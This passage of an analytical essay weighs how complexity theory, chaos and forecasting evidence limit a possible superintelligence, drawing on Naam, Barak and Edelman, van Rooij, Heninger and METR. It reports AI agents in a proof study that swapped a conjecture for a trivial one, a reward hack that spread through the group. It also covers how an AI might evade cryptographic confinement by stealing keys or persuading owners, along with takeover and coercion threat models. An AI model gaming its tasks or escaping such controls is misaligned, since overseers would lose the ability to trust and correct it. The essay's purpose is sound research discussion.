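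The figure seems to come from the following calculation. Suppose a designer's work in a fixed time is proportional to its intelligence, and designing a mind of intelligence I takes I² units of work. A designer of intelligence 2 does 2 units of work and produces a mind of intelligence √2, or about 1.41, which is 70 percent of 2.

This conflicts with Naam's starting point. On the same scale, a team of intelligence 1 could build only an AI of intelligence 1, but Naam supposes that it built one of intelligence 2, which would take 4 units of work. The AI would do 8 units in the same time and build a successor of intelligence √8, or 2.83, which is 41 percent better than itself. Gwern points out more simply that the AI could copy itself, so it would never have to settle for a worse successor.

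Naam's broader point survives the correction. His second post includes a chart by a reader, Paul Baumbart, which does assume that a mind of intelligence 1 can build one of intelligence 2. In nearly every case where difficulty grew faster than intelligence, progress levelled off. With quadratic difficulty, the rule above becomes

next I = √(4 × current I)

and the successive minds have intelligences of 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on, approaching 4.

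The levelling off depends on giving every generation the same computing power and time. Naam notes that the chart leaves out general improvements in hardware. If the 4 in the formula doubles with each generation, the sequence becomes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and never levels off. If difficulty grows exponentially instead, each doubling of resources adds only a roughly constant amount of intelligence.

Resources have grown quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They accept that research gets harder. By one estimate, keeping chips improving at their historic rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. But if effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI systems doing research after little more than a year. Those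 systems would still have to wait for experiments and new chips, and nobody knows how long the growth will last.

Even if progress levels off, it may level off far above human ability. In the corrected example, it stops at four times the intelligence of the whole team. Gwern notes that a cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse but does not seem 11 times as clever. A human has 113 times as many as a cat, and diminishing returns did not stop humans from remaking the planet. Naam's argument is a good reason to doubt that an AI on a fixed computer could keep improving faster and faster. But he had no measurement of how quickly minds become harder to design, so he could not say where the improvement would stop.

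### The general argument in eight steps

Gwern also reconstructs a more general argument, in which the hardness of everyday tasks makes AI unimportant:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve belong to hard classes, such as the NP-hard problems.
2. Anyone can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than other agents can.
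4. Solving a slightly larger task brings only a slightly larger reward.
5. Slightly larger rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. An AI that becomes the best agent will therefore make little difference.
7. If each AI makes little difference, all of them together will too.
8. AI as a whole will therefore make little difference.

Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but considers each of the first five questionable or false. Rejecting one of them defeats the argument, though it does not show that AI will be powerful.

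A strong objection to step 1 is that ordinary cases of a problem can be much easier than the worst cases, with cryptography as the main exception. Programs have found a provably shortest tour of 85,900 places. Others translate planning tasks into SAT and solve them even when the translation has more than a million true-or-false variables and 100 million conditions.

Another objection to step 1 is that an approximate answer can be good enough. By 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474 percent longer than the shortest possible one. For a delivery company, that difference would not matter. But some problems are hard even to approximate, including several kinds of planning with only a partial view of the world, so this objection has to be checked task by task.

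Randomness helps less. A program that makes random choices may give a wrong answer, but running it repeatedly can make an error very unlikely. If each run of a test misses a mistake with probability 1/4, the chance that 20 independent runs all miss it is less than one in a trillion. Most theorists suspect that random choices never make an intractable problem tractable, but nobody has proved this.

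Changing a hard problem is often more effective than solving it. A warehouse owner can put markers on the floor so that a robot always knows where it is and doesn't have to plan without that knowledge, which is much harder. Gwern also cites the documents Edward Snowden leaked from the US National Security Agency. They showed that the agency had many ways to read secret messages without breaking a cipher, such as intercepting computers in the post, tapping cables and using legal orders to obtain keys. Even the hard problems of cryptography may therefore do little to stop a resourceful opponent.

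Step 3 ignores constant factors. Two agents can use methods whose running times grow at the same rate, while one runs a thousand times as fast. If the work grows as n², the faster agent can handle problems about 32 times as large in the same time, but if the work grows exponentially, it gains very little. Step 3 is therefore correct for tasks that need exponential time, and Gwern's suggestion that a powerful agent could use more hardware is weak for such tasks.

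Steps 4 and 5 are least plausible where agents compete. A runner can win a race by a fraction of a second. A shipping company that removes the last 1 or 2 percent of waste from its routes may greatly increase its profits, because they are only a few percent of its revenue. Small advantages can also accumulate. Gwern estimates that a 2016 chess engine would have a 94 percent chance of winning each game against Magnus Carlsen, which would give it about a 99.8 percent chance of winning a best-of-five match. If a project's output is the product of seven factors, an agent that is 10 percent better on each will produce nearly twice as much. This is a strong objection, but it doesn't apply everywhere, because rivals can sometimes copy an advantage before it grows.

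Step 7 doesn't account for how many AIs there could be. A human Go champion needs at least 15 years of training, while a trained program can be copied onto any suitable computer. AIs that were no better than human experts at any task could still transform society if there were billions of them.

Aaronson makes a more basic point in a passage that Gwern quotes. If P ≠ NP, the limit applies to all ordinary digital computers and plausibly to human brains too. To defeat humanity, robots would need only "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that people owe to evolution, not a fast way to solve every NP problem. Heuristics are rules of thumb that usually work. Aaronson is right that a limit on both sides does not determine how far apart their abilities are, but it also does not show that robots will have the better heuristics.

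Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, argued more modestly that because some mathematical problems will always be difficult for computers, people who can work on them need not fear running out of work, "at least for now". There will always be unsolved problems, but that doesn't mean people will be the ones to solve them, as the AI proofs of 2026 illustrate.

### A theorem about learning human behaviour

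*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes the stronger claim that creating AI with human-like cognition is itself intractable. If so, any AI systems people build in the near future are "at best decoys".

The proof imagines an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw examples of human behaviour whenever she likes. According to Neerlandistiek (2024), which reported on a talk by van Rooij, the theorem needs no additional assumptions about the class of models. Each example pairs a situation s with a behaviour b, and the examples come from a probability distribution D. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set of those that would be human-like in situation s. Given a size limit K, the engineer has to find a program A, no longer than K, such that

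Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a situation drawn from D. On the right, |B_s|/|B| is the chance that a behaviour picked at random would be human-like, and n measures the size of the situation. The margin ε(n) can shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. For example, if 10 of 1,000 possible replies to a question are human-like, random replies succeed 1 percent of the time, and the program has to do only slightly better. The engineer's method may fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success also shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

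The theorem is that this undemanding task is intractable, assuming a standard conjecture somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP. The proof starts from a problem that Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 to be hard. In that problem, each example is a string of bits with a label of 0 or 1. We know that either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and we have to find out which.

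Suppose a learning method could always complete the engineer's task. We could give it the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, then test the resulting program on new examples. If the program clearly did better than guessing, a good short program must exist. If repeated attempts produced no program that did so, then almost certainly no good short program exists. The learning method would therefore solve Hirahara's problem quickly, which contradicts the conjecture.

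Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that van Rooij and colleagues use D in two senses. They introduce it as the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. They therefore prove that no method can learn every such distribution, which was already well known, but not that human behaviour is one of the distributions that are hard to learn.

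Guerzhoy points out that nothing in the proof depends on the data being about people. The proof would apply equally to telling dark images from light ones by their average brightness, which a program can learn easily. He compares the mistake to calling one particular SAT puzzle hard because SAT in general is hard.

Van Rooij has stressed that the proof covers only distributions that a computer can sample efficiently. Guerzhoy replies that these still include many distributions that look nothing like human behaviour. In some, a cryptographic function scrambles each situation to produce the "behaviour".

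One possible repair is to argue that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose output nobody can learn to predict. Guerzhoy doubts that people can run such algorithms in their heads. They can do more with pen and paper, but then the data could include their written steps, which might make learning easier. Someone who encodes messages with a secret random key produces unpredictable text, but an AI could behave just like a person without being able to predict that text.

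Dr Ingenia's ideal conditions do not make the argument work either. Van Rooij and colleagues say these conditions make the difficulty of her task a reliable lower bound on the difficulty for real engineers. She does have better data than any company, but her method must work for every distribution, while a company's has to work only for the one that people produce. Real methods are also suited to some patterns more than others, as convolutional neural networks are to images.

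Guerzhoy claims only that the theorem leaves open whether human behaviour is hard to learn, and his objection is convincing. Proving that it is hard would require a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which published the original paper, has since published his critique. Van Rooij and her co-authors still rely on the theorem in a later article that warns psychologists about the promises of "hyped AI".

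Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds a less convincing argument. Physical processes produced people who use language. He argues that if producing such beings is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. But as he points out in reply to van Rooij, a problem that is intractable in general can still have easy instances. Evolution produced one human species, so its success is not evidence about whether P = NP. It does show that a planet's resources and a few billion years were enough to produce people who use language.

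The same paper classifies many other doubts about language models. Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of them, when stated precisely, amount to the claim that a model cannot learn some ability from a feasible amount of data. Researchers can test that claim for any particular ability by training models.

### Tasks that cost more than a model's own computation

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The amount of computation before each token depends on the size of the model and the length of the text so far, but not on how hard the question is. In 2025 Varin Sikka and Vishal Sikka argued in *Hallucination Stations* that a model therefore cannot reliably perform a task that needs more computation than the model does before each token. They appeal to the time hierarchy theorem, which states that some tasks need more time than others. They also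 argue that a model cannot reliably check the results of such tasks, because checking may need as much computation.

For a short text, a typical model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads. A model with 3 billion parameters therefore performs about 120 billion operations to read a 20-token question. Suppose the question gives a number and asks for the result of applying a scrambling rule to it a trillion times. If there is no shortcut, the model cannot have worked out the answer by the time it starts to reply.

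A model can get around this by reasoning for longer. Each extra token adds a round of computation, and the model can write down intermediate results and read them later. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal have proved that an idealized version of the transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can solve all polynomial-time problems and no others if it may write a polynomial number of intermediate tokens.

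The Sikkas reply that a single step of the reasoning may require too much computation, and that models write far too few tokens for the hardest tasks. Their first point is weak, because a model can break a large step into smaller ones. The second is a practical limit. At 100 tokens a second, a model that wrote one token for each application of the scrambling rule would need more than 300 years. Genewein and colleagues also observe that today's models soon stop improving as they get more computing power to work on an answer.

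External tools are a better solution. The model can write a few lines of code to apply the rule, and an ordinary computer applying it a billion times per second will finish in about 17 minutes. Tools can also do some of the checking, as Lean does for formal proofs. The Sikkas' argument therefore gives a limit on what a language model can do on its own, but has little bearing on what it can do with a computer. With or without one, a model still can't do tasks that require too much computation for any computer.

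Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that any model that answers yes or no to every halting question must be wrong infinitely often. If it made only finitely many mistakes, we could correct them with a lookup table and have a program that solves the halting problem, which is impossible. Tools cannot remove this limit, because a model with tools is still a program.

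But infinitely many mistakes can still be extremely rare. There are infinitely many powers of ten, yet only 13 of the first trillion whole numbers are powers of ten. A model can also decline to answer. If it answered only when a reliable checker had confirmed a proof, it would never be wrong, though it would leave some questions unanswered. Mohsin and colleagues reasonably count a refusal as a sign of incompleteness, but an incomplete reasoner can still be far better than any person.

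### Too many possibilities to consider

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that an AI devoted to a single goal would be overwhelmed by its options. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^2000 possible 500-word replies, and the real world offers even more possibilities. An AI that wanted to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to think about termites, sunspots, software bugs and nesting birds, then about how its countermeasures might interfere with one another. Heylighen concludes that scenarios like Bostrom's are "astronomically implausible", however intelligent the AI is.

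His own account of language models shows why this doesn't follow. The models write good replies without comparing 10^2000 texts because they have learned which words could plausibly come next. An AI could look for plausible steps towards power in the same way, and it would have to deal only with the obstacles most likely to stop it, as ambitious people do.

Heylighen's other defence is that models learn human values together with human knowledge, so they would never rate a plan to harm people as plausible. This is a claim about training rather than complexity, and there is evidence against relying on it. Genewein and colleagues describe groups of AI agents that could not reach their goals by standard methods and began coordinating to try unintended ones. In one study, agents assigned to prove difficult conjectures found a bug that let them replace a conjecture with a trivial one. The trick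 spread quickly through the group, although some agents exposed it and organized a boycott.

### Hard problems as barriers

In the Pebblebed essay, Keith Adams argues that debates about AI should rely on hardness rather than "intelligence", because only hardness has a precise meaning. He suggests using hard problems to confine AI, much as cryptographers use them to protect messages. Even if nobody does this, he expects an AI to run into naturally occurring hard problems, as people do.

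The suggestion is useful for some purposes. For example, a laboratory machine could refuse any order without a valid digital signature, and an AI without the key probably couldn't forge one. But it might steal the key or persuade its owner to sign. In the discussion of *10 quick takes about AGI*, the essay's writer expects some ciphers to withstand even a superintelligence, but doubts that this would matter if the superintelligence could take your computer apart. Adams accepts that he has no general way to use cryptography to make AI safe. Natural hard problems offer even less protection, since they also hinder the AI's human opponents.

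Adams also overstates how firm the barriers are. He writes that all serious people who study the question believe P ≠ NP, and that complexity theory is therefore an extremely strong foundation. But cryptography relies on stronger assumptions than P ≠ NP, and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis showed that experts can be wrong about a widely used conjecture.

Genewein and colleagues accept that complexity theory limits even a superintelligence but call such negative results "somewhat vacuous in practice". For example, no superintelligence will play provably perfect chess, but one can still play extremely well. To matter in practice, a limit would have to apply to a problem that is hard to solve even approximately, and they say theorists know much less about such problems.

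Even approximate solutions can be hard to find. In a 3-SAT puzzle where every condition mentions three different switches, setting the switches at random meets seven eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved that if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any larger fixed share, even for puzzles in which some setting meets every condition. But this is another worst-case result, and programs often do much better on the puzzles people want to solve.

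Genewein and colleagues add that for many problems, running an approximation that needs little computation may be the only way to find out how good it is. They therefore expect to learn more about future AI by measuring how performance improves with computing power and extrapolating the trend. Such extrapolations have often been accurate, but some have failed.

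## How far a bounded agent can outdo people at prediction and strategy

Measurements also bear on the narrower claim that AI will far surpass people at short tasks but gain little over them in long-term strategy. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that this will happen because the world is unpredictable. If they are right, an AI could be a brilliant engineer but a fairly ordinary general or chief executive.

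### The case for a small advantage over long horizons

A detailed weather model easily beats a rule of thumb at predicting tomorrow's weather, but for a particular day two months from now, neither does much better than the seasonal average. Barak and Edelman expect the same pattern in economics and politics, with extra intelligence helping less the further ahead one predicts.

They call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as with a chess game, a bridge design or a piece of software. Raising a company's value over ten years is a long-term goal, because nobody can assess the strategy with confidence until the company has tried it.

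Barak and Edelman imagine two companies, one with a human chief executive who has AI engineers and advisers, and one that uses AI for everything. The human can follow advice that the AI can explain, such as selling a product at a loss to win customers. An AI chief executive would do better only if it had good plans that nobody could explain, like a queen sacrifice in chess whose only justification is an enormous tree of possible replies. Barak and Edelman think the real world is too chaotic for such plans to help much.

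They apply this to the fear that AI will take control from people. A hostile AI would face people with their own powerful AI for short-term tasks, so it would need a large advantage in long-term planning to win.

Barak and Edelman's evidence about people comes from the Swedish army's entrance tests. Men who became doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, compared with 0.85 for heads of companies with at least 250 employees and 0.6 for mayors. Yet the company heads earned three times as much as the doctors. They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent, about three standard deviations above average.

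The test scores don't support this conclusion. Suppose success as a leader depends equally on ten unrelated traits, one of which is intelligence. People three standard deviations above average overall would be, on average, only about 0.95 standard deviations above average in each trait, which is close to the Swedish figure. But an agent ten standard deviations above average in intelligence and average in everything else would slightly outperform them. Modest scores among leaders are therefore compatible with a large benefit from much higher intelligence.

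Edelman, commenting on the forum LessWrong as benedelman, agreed that this might be the weakest point in the essay. He said that good evidence about intelligence and long-term planning is very hard to find, and that this was a major source of his uncertainty. He added that leaders might get the same benefit from short-term AI as from being cleverer themselves.

The comparison with weather is also weak because temperatures vary around a seasonal average, while wealth and technology have grown for centuries. Someone who can't predict which products will sell in twenty years can still predict that money, factories and skilled staff will be useful whatever sells. Simple rules may be enough to predict this, but an agent that was better at acquiring those resources would still have an advantage.

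### Pinball and the difference between predicting and controlling

In AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), Heninger and Johnson use "headroom" for the gap between human ability and the best possible ability. Of the three games they use as examples, noughts and crosses has no headroom, because most people learn as children how to force a draw. Chess has plenty. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, gives the highest human rating ever as 2882 and puts the best engines above 3600. Under the rating formula, a player that far behind would be expected to score fewer than two points in a hundred games.

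According to Heninger and Johnson, planning in pinball is impossible once the ball bounces more than a few times before it returns, because small errors in its predicted path grow about fivefold with each bounce. They use this to dismiss stories in which an AI makes someone speak in a slightly different tone of voice and so starts a long chain of events that ends in human extinction, since no intelligence could predict such a chain.

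But good pinball players can score well even though no one can predict the ball very far ahead. As Heninger explains, they catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to them. A commenter in the discussion *You can’t predict a game of pinball* concludes that the highest achievable score is almost unlimited.

A player who could correct the ball's course after every bounce would not have to avoid the posts. If each correction put the ball within a distance ε of the intended path, the error would grow to about 5ε by the next bounce, and the next correction would bring it back within ε, however long the game lasted. Correcting the ball 1,000 times requires about as much information in total as predicting 1,000 bounces in advance, but each observation has to supply less than one digit.

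Chaos can even be useful, since a small push at the right moment can have a large effect. In the 1980s NASA engineers used a little leftover fuel to send the spacecraft ISEE-3 more than 50 million miles to a comet. The motion of a small body under the gravity of two large ones is very sensitive to small changes, and the engineers planned a route that used this sensitivity.

To control a system, an agent must also stay in contact with it and react quickly enough. Heninger and Johnson note that anyone who wanted to control the weather would have to adjust their actions daily. An opponent can also be unpredictable on purpose. In matching pennies, for example, the slower player can toss a coin to choose each move.

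Heninger and Johnson accept much of this. They write that people can sometimes redesign a system so that it is no longer chaotic, or choose which chaotic pattern it follows, so fewer things are unpredictable than are naturally chaotic. They also doubt Barak and Edelman's conclusion that people with narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence. They think unpredictability makes the difference in skill smaller than one might expect, but that nobody has shown the difference is close to zero.

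People already plan successfully in a chaotic world, so chaos alone cannot prevent an AI from planning better. To argue that an AI could do only slightly better, one must also assume that people have already found most of the regularities worth using. That would be surprising, given how much they have discovered in the last century.

### Advantages that grow with time

A long campaign usually consists of many shorter decisions, with a chance to look at the results in between. Suppose two rivals compete in a series of equally important rounds, and one has a 55 percent chance of winning each round. The stronger rival then has about an 82 percent chance of winning most of the rounds in a series of 100, and about a 99.9 percent chance in a series of 1,000. The stronger rival's advantage grows with the length of the campaign, even though neither rival has to predict anything beyond the current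 round.

The example assumes that the weaker rival never learns. Barak and Edelman would also object that the weaker rival could use AI in every round. The main question is therefore whether people with AI advisers can match an AI that acts alone.

Chess offers a discouraging precedent, which Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and an engine consistently beat engines playing alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since DeepMind's AlphaZero appeared in 2017 and engines became much stronger, presumably because the person no longer adds anything. A human strategist might likewise keep pace only by accepting whatever the advisers recommend. The outcome would then depend on whether the advisers were trustworthy and how long human approval took.

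### What human experts leave undone

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), Kaj Sotala used research on human experts to estimate how far an AI could surpass them. Experts learn patterns that guide what they notice, expect and do. Learning these patterns takes practice, clear feedback and a subject with stable regularities. Weather forecasters and chess masters have all three, but stockbrokers and intelligence analysts often lack good feedback, and studies have found that they perform poorly.

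Some activities reward skill even though results remain uncertain. Sotala cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who put poker and warfare in this group. A good general may lose a battle, but good decisions improve the odds of winning.

The clearest evidence of room for improvement comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest that Philip Tetlock helped to run. Forecasters gave probabilities for events such as a North Korean missile launch. The contest graded them by Brier score, the sum of squared errors over the possible outcomes. A perfect score is 0, and always saying 50 percent on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. In the first year, the best forecasters, or "superforecasters", scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters had reached 0.07. They were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead.

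That last result is hard to explain if chaos limited the ordinary forecasters. In a chaotic system where the initial error can grow tenfold before a forecast becomes useless, forecasting three times as far ahead would require data a hundred times as accurate. The superforecasters had no such data, and they even beat analysts with access to secret information. The ordinary forecasters probably made poor use of what they knew.

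Sotala thinks an AI could predict better than people by including many more factors in its model, investigating several at once and correcting the model after each mistake. According to Klein, people's mental simulations are usually limited to about three causes and six steps. In one of his examples, a professor predicted how Poland's economy would respond to capitalism using only inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. His predictions were fairly accurate, but he expected unemployment to rise faster than it did because he thought the government would close unproductive factories as promised.

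Sotala also cites a long-term study of young people in the top 1 percent of ability. Of the most able quarter of this group, 32 percent earned doctorates, compared with 20 percent of the least able quarter. The most able quarter were also more than seven times as likely to get a permanent post at a leading American university. Greater ability therefore still brings benefits well above the average, though these careers depend largely on work that others can check.

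He concludes that an AI could not make a single plan that covered every possibility, but could adapt to new situations faster than its opponents. This is more plausible than a flawless master plan. His further claim that an AI might become a dominant power within days or weeks has much less support, because he argues only that nothing he reviewed rules it out.

### AI against expert forecasters

In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published results from ForecastBench, which tests language models on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. It uses a version of the Brier score, adjusted for question difficulty, in which lower is better and always saying 50 percent scores 0.25. Superforecasters scored 0.081, equivalent to always giving 72 percent to what actually happens, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, equivalent to always giving 68 percent. By extending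 the trend, the institute estimated that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best AI systems. The score for each question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals led by about 20 points per question, so on average they gave the actual outcome about 1.22 times the probability that the AI team did. In the site's open summer tournament that year, however, a system from the British company Mantic finished eighth among more than 500 entrants.

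These AI systems were better forecasters than most people and somewhat worse than the best. They all date from 2025, so the results probably understate what newer systems can do. We also can't infer from these results how accurate forecasts could become. Two forecasters may score alike because both have reached the limit of what anyone could know, or because both miss the same things. If models move well past the superforecasters, we will know that the superforecasters had not reached that limit.

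### Persuasion

Barak and Edelman were sceptical that an AI could become superhuman at manipulating people. They compared it to persuading a dog to give up a bone, a task where they thought superior intelligence helps surprisingly little. In the discussion of *AI will change the world but won't take it over*, a reader replied that people are clearly better at this than other dogs, because they can, for example, distract the dog.

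Heninger and Johnson gave a more technical reason for doubt, which is that errors in a simulation of chaotic brain activity would become large in less than a second. An AI therefore could not try thousands of arguments on an exact simulation of you and pick the one that worked. They thought persuasion plausibly has a fairly low ceiling, but they had not yet checked how much the best human manipulators can achieve.

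*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, has since shown that the ceiling on persuasion is above the level of human experts. It found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

This is consistent with the point about brain simulation. A fundraiser can raise the share of people who give from 5 to 15 percent without being able to predict which people will give. Likewise, the AI only needed to choose arguments that worked better on average.

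The donations are stronger evidence than stated opinions would be, because people gave up money. But asking for a donation is a short task with an immediate result, unlike keeping someone's loyalty for years, especially if their friends, their rivals and their own AI systems are arguing against you. The study doesn't show that an AI could persuade a particular person to do something they strongly oppose.

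### Task length

METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. Its tasks are mostly in software and machine learning. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. The horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026. That is at least a 270-fold increase in three years, or a doubling about every four and a half months.

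AI progress has surprised even people who study it closely. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR employee reports that her January forecasts for the year seemed much too cautious a month later. When she made them, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours.

METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The earlier values have smaller problems. METR published a note in March 2026 on how its modelling choices affect the results, and a correction that month lowered recent values by up to 20 percent. *How to game the METR plot* objects that much of the 2025 debate about AI rested on only 14 tasks, whose topics were public, so a company could train for them even by accident. These are good reasons to distrust small differences between models, but they are unlikely to explain most of a 270-fold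 increase.

A 16-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can be left alone for 16 hours. If it makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate, it would complete 90 percent of tasks that take about two and a half hours, 99 percent of 14-minute tasks, and only about one in a thousand tasks that take a working month (160 hours). A model that can notice and repair its mistakes would do better on the longer tasks.

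Barak and Edelman's claim largely passes this test, because they distinguish short-term from long-term tasks by whether people can judge the result rather than by how many hours the work takes. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes AI systems that complete very large software projects when the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas. These projects still count as short-term tasks under Barak and Edelman's definition.

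One of their supporting arguments now looks weaker. They wrote in 2022 that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, had had very little success outside games and other simple settings. They expected it to struggle with long tasks because most attempts would fail before earning any reward. *METR Time Horizons* links the recent speed of progress to the growth of this kind of training. According to the post, horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and this growth should slow in 2026 or 2027 once reinforcement learning uses a large share of computing budgets.

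### Campaigns that last for years

All these measurements come from tasks with a definite end, such as a forecast that proves right or wrong, a donation, or a program that passes its tests. None involves an opponent who spends years learning how to stop the agent. If horizons kept doubling every four and a half months, they would reach a working year of 2,000 hours around the end of 2028, but they would still measure performance on self-contained tasks rather than in struggles between organizations.

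More time could help either side. Chess players do much better against a handicapped engine when they can think for longer, and researchers found KataGo's weakness by practising against a fixed copy of it. A rival in a long campaign could look for similar weaknesses, though an AI that kept learning might remove them first.

Practice is also scarce, because a ten-year strategy produces one result per decade. If each step of a plan has a 5 percent chance of leading to a dead end, fewer than 1 percent of 100-step attempts succeed, and a learner rewarded only for complete success would rarely learn what works. Human leaders have the same problem, and they can't share experience as easily as copies of one AI can. A thousand copies running a thousand small companies would collect a thousand years of business experience in one year, although one recession could mislead them all.

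One could test Barak and Edelman's two-company comparison directly by having firms run entirely by AI compete for several years with firms whose human leaders have AI advisers. One contest would be weak evidence because luck matters so much in business. If the AI-run firms won 55 percent of the time, it would take about 400 contests for their lead to reach two standard errors, the usual minimum for ruling out chance.

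## Which features of the feared superintelligence fail and which survive

An AI could beat people at most things without any of the five godlike powers that arguments about superintelligence sometimes assume. None of the five is possible in its perfect form, but the reasons differ, and so does what an agent can still do with an imperfect version.

| Feature | Ground of impossibility | Conditional on an unproved conjecture? | Best bounded version | How it degrades |
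|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless prediction | Contradiction, for a predictor that is part of its world; inexact data, for chaotic systems | No | Probabilities that the forecaster keeps updating | Accuracy declines gradually, but being right about everything disappears at once |
| Knowledge of every consequence | Uncomputability | No | A theorem prover, with reasonable credences about whatever it has not settled | The share of settled questions declines gradually, but settling all of them disappears at once |
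| Optimal learning | Uncomputability | No | Learners that consider fewer hypotheses, such as large neural networks | Performance on chosen tasks declines gradually, but the limit on mistakes in every computable world disappears at once |
| Optimal planning | Computational hardness, or undecidability if the number of steps has no limit | For some problems only | Search guided by learned judgement, as in chess engines | Skill declines gradually, but being unbeatable disappears at once |
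| Perfect goal pursuit | Computational hardness | Yes, on P ≠ NP | The best program that a given machine can run | Usefulness declines gradually, but never being exploitable disappears at once |

The uncomputable features are physically impossible only if no physical process can compute what programs cannot. Genewein and colleagues describe a version of this assumption as widely accepted but disputed, since the physicist Roger Penrose has proposed that consciousness may depend on uncomputable physics.

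### Do real agents approach the ideals?

Norton's distinction between limit systems and limit properties led to three questions about any ideal agent. Does it exist as a limit? Do the properties of real agents approach its properties? Does this happen fast enough to matter?

Like Norton's infinite sphere, a predictor that is right about everything in its own world is mathematically impossible, though one that is always right about a single topic can exist. In chaotic systems, better data brings forecasters closer to perfect prediction only very slowly, and for the weather there may be a fixed limit on how far ahead they can predict, however good their data.

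We can consistently define a reasoner that believes everything its beliefs imply, and logical inductors approach this ideal. But no program can calculate in general how long they take to get close to it, so the ideal is almost no help in predicting what an AI will have proved by a given date.

AIXI exists as a mathematical object once someone has chosen a reference machine, and programs can come close to its score. But the choice of machine can change AIXI's behaviour completely, so good learners do not all approach a single ideal. Approximating any version of AIXI by brute force is also too slow to be useful.

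For a game on a fixed board, a perfect player exists in principle as a finite table of moves. A strong real player can still have different properties, as Leela's handicap games showed. KataGo's flaw showed that an agent's skill can also improve much faster than its resistance to exploitation.

The idea of a perfect maximizer of expected utility also contains no contradiction. But agents with limited computing time may not come to resemble one as they improve, because the time-limited agents Camara studied could sometimes do better by making inconsistent choices.

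### Why guarantees disappear at once

Superiority over people usually means making better decisions on average, which doesn't guarantee that every decision is right. Suppose a person makes the right decision 99 percent of the time and an AI does so 99.9 percent of the time. In 1,000 decisions, the person makes about ten mistakes and the AI about one. But if the mistakes are independent, the chance that the AI makes none is only 37 percent. An opponent who can choose the situation may make a rare mistake happen regularly, as KataGo's opponents did.

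Solomonoff's uncomputable learning method makes at most L mistakes on data produced by a program of L bits. But for any predictor that a computer can run and that always finishes its calculations, we can write a slightly longer program that runs the predictor and outputs the opposite of each bit it predicts. The predictor is wrong about every bit of that output, though it may still predict everything people care about very well.

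*Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* describes an argument with a similar gap. According to this argument, people should not expect to notice exploitable inconsistencies in a superintelligence, because the AI could notice any that they could. This does not follow from superior skill alone, since attackers found a weakness in KataGo that its own training had missed. The argument is more plausible for an AI that studies its own behaviour, but even then it supports only an expectation, not a guarantee. AI Impacts makes the more modest claim that a system moving towards expected utility maximization will probably behave differently as a result, even if it never gets there.

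Guarantees survive in small domains such as checkers, where programs can always get at least a draw. In *Superintelligent*, Yudkowsky allows for such cases by defining a superintelligence as a system that, in every cognitive domain, is either optimal or better than all humans by a significant margin. Such a system could not beat a competent player at noughts and crosses, but it would play optimally, so the definition requires perfection only where a significant lead over humans is impossible.

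### Arguments that use perfection

Some frightening stories about AI need an almost perfect predictor, including the long chains of manipulation that Heninger and Johnson dismissed. AI Impacts discusses a threat in which a superintelligence says it will simulate many copies of you in your present situation and torture them unless you obey. You can't tell whether you are one of the copies, so you give in. AI Impacts argues that chaos in the brain would make good enough copies hard to produce. This objection is weaker here than against chains of manipulation, because the copies would only have to be unsure which one they were, not keep behaving exactly as you do.

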